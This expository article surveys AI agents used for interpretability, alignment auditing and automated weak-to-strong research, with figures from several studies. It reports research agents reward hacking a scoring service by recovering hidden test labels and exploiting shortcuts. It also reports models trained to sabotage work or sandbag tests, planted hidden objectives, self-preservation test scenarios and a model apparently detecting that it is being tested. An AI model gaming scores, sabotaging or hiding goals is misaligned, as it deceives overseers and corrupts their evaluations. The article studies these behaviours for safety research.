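The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 Small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model correctly continues with "Mary". The circuit relies heavily on attention heads, components that assign a weight to each earlier token and copy information to the current position, mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. In the account published in 2022, some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a group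 called name movers then copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

The agent had three main tools for working out what a head does. The first shows the head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight it gives each earlier token. If a head at the final "to" puts 80% of its weight on "Mary", it is probably moving information about Mary.

The second tool, the logit lens, shows what the head contributes. A language model normally converts its internal state into next-word probabilities only at the end. The logit lens applies that final conversion to the output of a single component, here the head. If the resulting probabilities strongly favour "Mary", the head is pushing the model towards that word.

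Neither tool shows whether the model's answer depends on the head. To test that, researchers use activation patching, the kind of substitution that Huang and colleagues made with neurons. They replace the head's output on the original sentence with its output on a second sentence that has different names. If the probability of "Mary" falls, the head was contributing to that answer, and if it rises, the head was suppressing it. If the probability doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the head may be irrelevant or its output may have carried the same useful information in both sentences.

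### An agent against a single pass

Haklay and colleagues collected six published circuit analyses by human researchers. Two cover the task with Mary and John, in different models. The others cover comparing years, forming acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and keeping track of which object is in which box. The circuits range from 8 components to 64. For each task, the agent received the list of components and 20 example prompts, so it only had to explain the circuit's parts, not find the circuit.

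For each component, the agent started with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. It proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments to distinguish between them, and repeated this until it was satisfied. Its instructions required patching. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component, and made 6,382 calls in total. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, without running further experiments.

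In one run, the agent examined head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) of GPT-2 Small, which the published analysis lists as a name mover. In the initial results, the head attended mainly to the person who was not giving anything. The agent considered five explanations, including that the head depends on verbs of giving and that it favours the name mentioned first. To test these, it wrote sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person.

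The agent concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action, does not respond to companies, and raises the probability of the right name by 8 to 16 percentage points. It also claimed that the head carries information about structure rather than the identity of the name. This seems to conflict with the published account, in which the head copies the name itself.

The comparison system, also built on Claude Opus 4.1, couldn't choose any experiments. It received results from all the tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen sentences for the patching, and had to explain each component in a single pass. GPT-5 then judged both systems by matching each explanation to one of that circuit's published descriptions. The researchers also measured how well the groups of components matched the published ones.

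The agent could choose its own experiments, but it did about as well as the single pass, with no consistent gain. Both came fairly close to the human analyses without consistently matching them.

One possible reason is that the researchers had already made the most important choices by selecting the components, prompts and tools. The fixed results may have contained most of what Claude needed. In the test with the dogs, by contrast, the fixed photographs weren't enough to separate the animal from its background.

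The score may also have been too coarse to show what the experiments added. In the circuit that compares years, the judge had only two descriptions to choose from, so a vague explanation would score about as well as a precise one. The explanation of head 9.9 made a doubtful claim about identity but could still match the name-mover description.

The score also compares only final answers, so it gives no credit for how a system reached them. The agent checked whether its ideas held for sentences unlike the ones it had received, such as one about a company sending a proposal to a client. The single pass could not make such checks, which Haklay and colleagues regard as a real advantage of the agent.

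### Why matching a published answer proves little

The published descriptions may also be wrong. One team had labelled head 2.6 in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that didn't call this a previous-token head would lose marks, even though its description may be better.

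The box-tracking circuit contains a larger example. Its published analysis identifies a group of 40 heads that retrieve the object in the box the prompt asks about, and says they attend to that object. Haklay and colleagues measured how often each head attended most strongly to the correct object across 500 examples. The rates ranged from 2% to 90%, and only 12 of the 40 heads did so more than half the time. A head with a low rate may still contribute to the answer in some other way, but the published description doesn't explain how.

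Memory is a more serious problem for this kind of test. The researchers asked Claude, without tools or web access, what it knew about the circuit for Mary and John. It listed the circuit's main groups of heads, including the exact positions of all three name movers. Claude may therefore have seen the answers during training, and its instructions told it which head it was examining. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit but got some positions wrong.

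This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during its analyses that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, although one from the single pass included "name mover". Its imperfect scores might also have reassured the researchers if they hadn't asked Claude directly.

A model can also guess well without remembering. Claude said it didn't know the published findings on the box-tracking circuit, but it then gave a general account of how such a circuit would have to work, and this broadly resembled them. It described linking objects to boxes and retrieving the right one later. Researchers have described only a few kinds of attention head in well-known circuits, so a plausible guess has a good chance of being right.

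To find out whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled the numbers that each tool returned, for example giving the attention weight for "Mary" to some other word, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the real results, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled ones. The experiment covered seven noise levels on the Mary and John task, with three runs at each level. Both systems did much worse once α rose above 0.7. The noise would have made little difference if Claude had been reciting the circuit from memory and ignoring the data, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

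The noise test doesn't rule out that memory helped. Scores barely fell at moderate noise levels, but Claude may have relied on memory, or it may have found the real pattern despite the noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8 and the shuffling moves this weight to "store". At α = 0.6, "Mary" keeps at least 0.32 and "store" rises to at least 0.48, so the wrong word looks more important in this sentence. Over ten sentences, the false peak will land on different kinds of word while the smaller peak stays on the recipient, so a careful reader could still find the real pattern.

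A system that has memorized the circuit but follows the data when the two conflict would also collapse under heavy noise, even though its success on clean results came partly from memory. Testing the agent on a circuit that nobody had published before the model's training ended would better distinguish such a system from one that relies only on the data, though somebody would first have to analyse that circuit by hand.

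### Checking a grouping without human answers

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's behaviour. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. They swap each set separately between the two heads and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the probabilities diverge. The distance between the two heads is the average of the two measurements over 40 examples.

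A silhouette score then shows whether the heads in a group really are close together. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. The highest possible score is 1, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The researchers averaged the scores over all heads in a circuit and reported results for five of the six tasks:

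| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best run | Single pass, mean | Single pass, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
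| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Both systems did better than random grouping on every task, so they had found some real structure. Neither system's average beat the published groups on any task, and both were clearly worse on the boxes task. The agent averaged higher than the other system on the two Mary and John tasks and lower on the other three. This measure doesn't rely on human descriptions, and much like GPT-5's judgments, it showed no consistent advantage from choosing the experiments.

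The results varied a lot between runs. The agent's acronym groupings scored −0.02 on average, but the best scored 0.30, nearly twice the published grouping's score. Someone who ran the agent once could get a good analysis or a poor one, and couldn't tell which from the explanation alone. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose the best of several runs, which reduces the reliability problem but takes modestly more computing.

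It is less clear how far to trust that choice. On four of the five tasks, groupings with better silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the published ones, but on the Pythia model the two were almost unrelated. The published grouping for the colour task scored 0.02, so either that grouping is poor or the measure misses what its heads have in common. The check also doesn't test the agent's descriptions of the heads, since two interchangeable heads belong together even if the agent has described both wrongly.

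The researchers call the method a proof of concept. It can't replace a test with a known answer, such as FIND's hidden functions. Researchers can create such a test for a full-sized language model by training a flaw into the model and having an agent look for it.

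## Can agents find a flaw hidden in a model?

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a flaw and hide it, and a second team tries to find the flaw without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, it can check the second team's work, which is rarely possible with features and circuits. The game also resembles the audits that AI companies already do. Before Anthropic releases a new model, for example, its researchers search for behaviour they didn't intend, such as sycophancy or hidden goals.

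In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the game with four teams of human researchers. The target model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken. This hidden goal produced 52 odd habits, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. After a period of free investigation, Anthropic told the teams about one of the habits and asked for its root cause. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the hidden goal, but the fourth, which could see only the model's outputs, did not.

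People can play this kind of game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run an agent from scratch as many times as they like. This lets them measure how often the agent wins and compare its win rate with and without a particular tool.

### Three auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three agents that each do a different part of an audit.

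The investigator played the same game as the human teams. It could chat with the target, search the training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools to see which concepts were active inside the model. In one run, the interpretability tools suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the target. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of single runs. In many of the others, it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

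Boyer (2025) adds, in reading-group notes of the same title, that a run took three to eight hours, and that the agents lost track of tasks and often didn't page through long tool results. Anthropic also warns that the success rates may not carry over to other models, because it developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test.

The evaluation agent received a description of a behaviour and had to build a test for it, including the code and the analysis. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, which Boyer lists as self-promotion, hard-coding the answers to software tests, and deliberately doing research poorly. Some of the agent's tests had too many metrics and too few samples. Giving the agent an example of the behaviour made its tests worse.

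The red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with the target to look for worrying behaviour. It could write the target's instructions, supply the opening words of its replies, rewind a conversation and invent tools for the target to use. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

These ten behaviours were easier to plant than the goal in the first game. According to Boyer, the researchers wrote them into the target's instructions, and the red-teaming agent sometimes used those instructions to uncover the behaviour. An auditor could not uncover a flaw that way if it came from training.

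### What pooling can and can't do

The gain from 13% to 42% came from running more investigators. If ten investigators work separately and each has a 13% chance of finding the hidden goal, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.87^10, or about 25%, so at least one should find it about 75% of the time.

Boyer mentions that the combining agent started with ten reports. If each had the usual 13% chance of being right, at least one was correct far more often than the combining agent succeeded. The agent seems to have often overlooked or rejected the right answer. More runs increase the chance that at least one finds the flaw, but someone still has to pick that report out from nine plausible wrong ones.

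Pooling also helps only if each run has some chance of success. If an agent gets one run at each of 100 different flaws and finds 13, it may have a 13% chance of finding any of them, in which case ten runs per flaw would find about 75. Or it may always find the same 13 and never the other 87, in which case more runs would find nothing new. The success rate of a single run is the same in both cases, so only repeated runs on the same flaws can distinguish them.

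Anthropic's own results show signs of such blind spots. Boyer's notes describe a version of the investigator that had only chat tools and made 50 attempts at each of the ten planted behaviours. It still failed to identify hard-coded test answers and deliberately poor research, two of the behaviours that the evaluation agent had also failed on.

### How Petri runs an audit

Anthropic developed its red-teaming approach further in a tool that other researchers can use, described in *Petri* (2025). A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. In one published example, a partner at a wealth-management firm asks the target model for portfolio advice, and the target comes across a file about an update tomorrow that will make it favour risky investments, which earn the firm higher fees. The scenario tests whether the target tries to protect its current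 goals.

A language model called the auditor then turns the instruction into a simulated scenario. It writes the target's instructions, plays the client, and invents the files and tools. Over many turns, the auditor adapts to what the target does. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach, but early versions rarely did this and just kept pressing the target.

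Finally, a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and picks out quotations relevant to the target's behavior. It writes a summary based on them and scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as user deception and self-preservation. Researchers read the highest-scoring transcripts and write better seed instructions for the next round. Researchers still supply most of the ideas, since Anthropic found that models at the time were not very good at inventing strategies, although they could turn one instruction into many variants.

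In a first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five language models each acted as auditor for every instruction, which gave 555 transcripts per target model. The same five each judged every transcript, for 2,775 sets of scores per target. The trial produced 7,770 conversations in all, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long, so the results depend heavily on the judges.

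Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. Judges also invented details of transcripts, though less often when they had to extract quotations first. Some broke the scoring rules by marking a transcript as misaligned, apparently to flag some other problem. Anthropic reduced this by adding scales such as "disappointing behavior", where judges could record such problems separately.

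The scores can help compare two models, but a single score means little by itself. Each score is an average over many scenarios, most of which don't test for the behaviour in question, so a different mix of scenarios would change it.

A target may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic suspects that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, and thinks its scores are slightly too favourable on behaviours such as self-preservation, which are tested with extreme or implausible scenarios. The auditor often made detection easier by inventing vaguely named tools or obviously artificial scenarios. Running more scenarios of the same kind wouldn't help, because the target could detect that all of them were tests.

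### What got lost in the average

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an internal version of Petri together with a human auditor. They trained three versions of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 variant to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code, but did not train them to hide what they were doing. The test also included two harmless models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts with the same settings as in a real audit. Bowman, who normally reviews such audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs without being told how they had been trained.

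He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. The agent's own report and average scores singled out only the most blatant saboteur.

The agent had found the evidence against the other two. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this information when it combined thousands of summaries. For example, if 21 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is 1.09, compared with 1.00 for a model that never sabotages anything. The harmless models in this game also behaved erratically, which made such a small difference harder to see. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

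Some of this difficulty came from the choice of models for comparison. The production version of Sonnet 4.5 behaves much better than the two harmless models did, and Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have caught all three saboteurs without help if they had used that version as the baseline. Still, ranking and reading the agent's transcripts caught two models that the average missed, without any improvement to the agent itself.

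### Do good tools make a good auditor?

Testing tools on one hidden goal or three saboteurs can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore built 56 target models with 14 planted behaviours for *AuditBench* (2026). Some models flatter everybody, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on example conversations, and in others by training them on documents that describe the behaviour. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made some models harder to audit than others.

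The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This scoring rule is generous, because in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten guesses was right without testing them all. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the test 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

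Three of the tools changed how the target produced text. With text completion, the target continued raw text outside any chat. With user sampling, it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the investigator wrote the first words of the target's reply. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together.

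| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an earlier Petri audit | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three tools were useless until a helper took over writing the prompts. Investigators given plain text completion never used it in two thirds of their runs. When they used prefilling, they often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. FIND's agents had a similar weakness. They refined ideas well but rarely tried inputs unusual enough to suggest new ones.

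Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by running each one on fixed inputs and having a language model guess the behaviour from the results. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help an agent that had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the output. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Some tools hurt the investigation by distracting the investigator. The honesty tool made targets confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then looked for those faults. With the Petri summaries, the investigator questioned the target only about a third as often as without them. It also spent much of that questioning on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours.

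In other cases, the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target hard-codes answers to software tests when it can't solve a problem. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator only asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this, but the investigator called it sycophancy.

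A different tool can sometimes expose a flaw that repeated attempts would miss. Investigators with only a chat window rarely discovered the targets' favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. With assisted user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the target treats people from different companies. The investigator then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one target with this behaviour and 14 of 16 on another.

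The Petri summaries lowered the overall success rate, but they helped with targets that defer to users who are wrong. Investigators with the summaries identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 with chat alone. This suggests pooling runs with different tools. If we treat the runs as independent and the targets as equally hard, two chat-only runs would find the behaviour about 46% of the time, while one run of each kind would find it about 74% of the time. For targets that care strongly about animals, two chat-only runs would almost always find the behaviour, and a mixed pair would still find it about 97% of the time.

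Interpretability tools helped less than the best assisted tools. On targets trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made no clear difference on the corresponding targets trained on conversations, and they lowered the average success rate on targets with the stronger training. These results need not contradict Anthropic's earlier finding that interpretability and training-data search were key to the first game. That game required finding the goal behind many habits, which a conversation may never reveal, whereas flattery shows up in ordinary replies. When Anthropic recreated the first game's target with an open model, simple chat-based methods failed again, but one internal feature related to reinforcement learning gave a clue.

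The design of *AuditBench* may also have limited these tools. The sparse autoencoder, for instance, showed the investigator only what was active on 50 general questions the researchers had chosen. A behaviour that appears only when an Anthropic employee asks for feedback might not show up on those questions.

The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

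### From planted flaws to natural ones

Agents may find planted flaws more easily than flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, which a more diffuse flaw might not do. The method of planting also matters, since they found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on conversations. Nobody knows which method produces flaws more like natural ones, or whether either produces a close match.

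Every target in *AuditBench* also has a flaw, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an investigator that always reports a problem. In a real audit, that habit would produce many false alarms. The saboteur game included only two harmless models.

The comparison could also be wrong in the other direction, because many natural flaws are not hidden and a company can use a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found behaviour in Claude Opus 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into spiritual themes, which the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Using Petri, Anthropic found that several models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

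These finds show that the agents can discover natural flaws, but their success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. The same is true of the 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Anthropic describes Petri's evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

Researchers can tell that an agent missed a flaw only if they learn about the flaw in some other way. Boyer's notes record one such case, in which the investigator, working on production models, found that a model would produce harmful content but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail.

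Flaws that involve deliberate concealment are likely to be even harder to find. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Sheshadri and colleagues warn about one kind of concealment, citing a game in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) in which the target models deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Human auditors who saw only the models' outputs could not reliably identify them.

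An auditor can avoid part of the problem by asking only how two models differ. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that looks for differences in behaviour and then checks each one. If the agent claims that a new model agrees with false statements more often than the old one, researchers can give both models the same statements and count how often each agrees. They can confirm the difference without a planted flaw, but the comparison would miss any flaw that both models share.

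## Did agents beat researchers at training a strong model with weak supervision?

The auditing agents looked for flaws that were already in a model. Agents can also try to invent something, such as a better training method. Anthropic had agents try this in a project published in April 2026, and picked a problem on which every method gets a single score.

Companies train chatbots by having people rate a model's answers, then making the highly rated kind of answer more common. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably check whether the code was safe or did what the user wanted, so they could not rate it properly.

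Researchers can't study that situation directly because no such model exists yet, so Burns and colleagues, who were at OpenAI, used language models for both sides. A small model, the teacher, stands in for the human and labels the training examples, making many mistakes. A larger model, the student, stands in for the superhuman system and trains on those labels. The experiment measures how far the student can surpass its teacher.

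The student might outperform its teacher because it has already been trained on a huge amount of text and may be able to recognize a good answer. In that case the labels only have to bring out this ability, and it matters less that many are wrong. But training pushes the student to match the labels, including the wrong ones. EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its teacher perfectly would be no better than the teacher. Some of OpenAI's students got worse towards the end of training as they began to pick up the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the student's error that also suggest using a good teacher and not training for too long.

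### Performance gap recovered

To score a method, researchers need two reference points. One is the teacher's own accuracy. The other is the ceiling, which is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels instead of the teacher's. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between them that a method covers:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In an example with invented numbers, the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that gets the student to 64.6% gains 4.6 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. A method that gets the student to 79.4% gains 19.4 points, so its PGR is 0.97. If the student ends up at 55%, worse than its teacher, the method's PGR is −0.25.

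When OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on standard language tasks, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions. Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the stronger model predicts which of a chatbot's replies people prefer. Anthropic's agents worked on a reward-modelling task.

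Burns and colleagues give two reasons their analogy may make the problem look easier than it is. First, today's models learn from text written by people, so a student has seen human-level work on most tasks before it trains on its teacher's labels, but no comparable record of superhuman work exists. Second, a future model will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than today's students copy a small model's mistakes.

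### Nine agents and a scoring service

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. The performance gap to recover between them was substantial, and a training run took less than two hours, so an agent could try many ideas.

The team built three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the chat task, the model chooses the better of two replies. In the other two, it judges whether a solution to a math problem or a piece of code is correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another from different sources or with harder problems. The team also tried to remove shortcuts. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't score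 well by rejecting all the hard ones.

For the human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another trains it only on the labels the teacher is confident about. A third uses no labels and tries to draw out what the student already knows. The fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task.

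The researchers then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same task. Each had its own isolated workspace, with tools for training models and the code for the human baselines. The agents decided what to try, shared findings on a forum, and uploaded their code for the others to use. The researchers kept the correct labels for the training and test data out of these workspaces. An agent could send a method's predictions to a scoring service on a remote server any number of times, and the service returned a PGR each time.

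After five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperformed human researchers and that automating this kind of research is already practical.

### How two of the methods work

The researchers describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. In the easiest to follow, which scored 0.68, the teacher labels all the training examples, and its confidence in each label is recorded. The student first makes two passes through the half with the more confident labels. It then makes three passes through the full set, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to its parameters) cut in half.

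Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 examples and gets 660 right, 400 in the half where it is more confident and 260 in the other. About a third of the labels in the full set are wrong, compared with a fifth in the confident half. A student that starts on the confident half can already do the task fairly well when it reaches the noisier examples. The smaller adjustments then make it harder for wrong labels to undo what it has learned.

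This is very close to one of the human baselines, which also trained on the confident labels but never used the rest. None of the human baselines scored above 0.23. Returning to the discarded half may make that much difference, but some of the gain may also have come from tuning and repeated scoring, which the agents could do far more of than the two authors.

Another method, which scored 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It prompts the untrained student to choose the better reply, using several wordings and both orders in case the student tends to pick whichever reply comes first. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example. It has no correct labels to compare with, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels. Finally, it combines the student's answers with the teacher's labels using Bayes'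 rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chose reply B. The method estimates that the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this. The weight for A is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the weight for B is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The new label is A, with a probability of 0.28 / 0.46, or about 61%. The student trains on these new labels, and the method then repeats the correction using the trained student's predictions instead of the untrained student's.

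Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, and say several worked in directions they had expected to fail. They call one idea alien because it keeps the training examples whose labels best fit how the student groups similar examples internally. They still spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

An agent that keeps adding tricks can end up with a method that works on only one dataset. The researchers therefore tracked the methods' complexity, using code length and ratings by Claude. Complexity rose with the scores at first, then levelled off while the scores kept rising, so the later gains apparently didn't come from adding more parts.

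### Where the agents started

To stop the agents from all pursuing the same idea, the researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting direction. For instance, they suggested that one use interpretability tools and that another change how much weight each training example gets. They also ran a second team of nine agents without starting directions. That team progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this score was almost three times the human baseline.

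The undirected agents quickly settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues measured this by having Claude sort the ideas into eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents working on each family at a given time. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If seven work on self-training and two on filtering data, it is about 0.8 bits, and if all nine work on the same family, it is zero. The entropy fell quickly in the undirected team, but the starting directions prevented this in the other team.

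This is weaker evidence than 18 independent agents would provide, because agents on the same team read each other's findings and the researchers compared only one team of each kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a similar comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with seven teams of each kind trying to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks. The five agents on a team each started from a different human researcher's idea, all started from the same idea, or started without one. Teams with different ideas began with a wider range of methods than teams with a shared idea (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but lost that advantage within about 20 methods. All three kinds of team ended up near 0.4 bits, and neither kind of human guidance improved the scores.

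The two projects may not conflict. The jailbreak teams received complete proposals instead of vague directions, and their agents all read the same literature survey. Detailed ideas also worked badly in the earlier project, where Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of them during development. Agents that worked from this pool made much less progress than agents with vague directions. The pool contained too much self-training, and many of its ideas sounded principled but didn't work. An agent with only a rough direction can drop a bad idea after an early failure.

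Letting agents choose the order of their work also seemed to help, for a similar reason. An early version of the system made each agent propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test and then do the full training. This routine pushed agents into full training before they had checked any assumptions their ideas depended on. Agents without a prescribed workflow tended to run a small experiment first. The researchers saw this pattern in many development runs but didn't test it at full scale.

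They also prefer to let the agent decide what to try next, rather than use an evolutionary search, which keeps the best-scoring methods and varies them. Such a search uses only the scores, so if a sound method fails because a setting made training unstable, it may drop the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, change the setting and try again. The forum worked best when every agent had its own copy of all the findings. When agents had to search a database instead, they mostly typed in keywords and missed results they didn't know to look for.

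### What the 0.97 measures

The agents could make unlimited submissions to the chat test and learned something about it from each one, so it was not a true held-out test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it had in effect become a validation set, data that researchers use to choose between methods. The best score on such a set tends to be too high because it partly reflects luck.

A rough calculation shows how much luck could matter. Suppose retraining with the same method but a different random starting point typically changes the PGR by 0.05 (one standard deviation). The best of 100 runs will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 0.125 too high. That could raise a true 0.85 to a reported 0.97, but it could not raise 0.23 that far. However, the effect of selection can compound over repeated rounds. In the most extreme case the researchers describe, an agent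 kept the luckiest model, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

OpenAI's team had also scored its methods against the correct answers many times. But it held back about half of its language tasks and its largest model, GPT-4, until the end, which gave it a cleaner final test.

With any practical limit on the number of submissions, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still gamed the score. Only a very strict limit, of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed this.

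The agents found other kinds of reward hacking too. Some recovered a few of the hidden test labels from the scoring service. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and others guessed whether a program was correct from signs of which language model had written it. These methods raise the PGR without showing anything about how to train a strong model with a weak teacher.

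None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The second test set didn't always help, because some of the shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data worked just as well on the harder problems. The researchers therefore ran the main experiment on the chat task, which was more resistant to hacking. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries. It is fairly simple to detect an agent reading off the answers, but much harder to detect hacks that rely on lucky runs, because researchers also rerun experiments for good reasons.

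Bowkis and colleagues cite the project as an example of the early stage of automation. They expect agents to later come up with new research problems and measures themselves, and they give weak-to-strong generalization and PGR as examples of such a problem and measure. In this project, the agents were given both, which people had worked out in 2023.

The human side of the comparison was also limited. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call it a "bounded human comparison" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The two researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. Even if both researchers worked eight hours a day for all seven days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The experiment shows that a team of agents searching freely did far better on this task than two researchers refining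 known methods, by a margin that luck alone is unlikely to explain. It doesn't show what two people would have achieved with the same freedom and a similar number of attempts.

### New tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues also applied two methods from the chat task to the mathematics and coding tasks. They could adjust the methods' numerical settings but not add or remove parts. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code.

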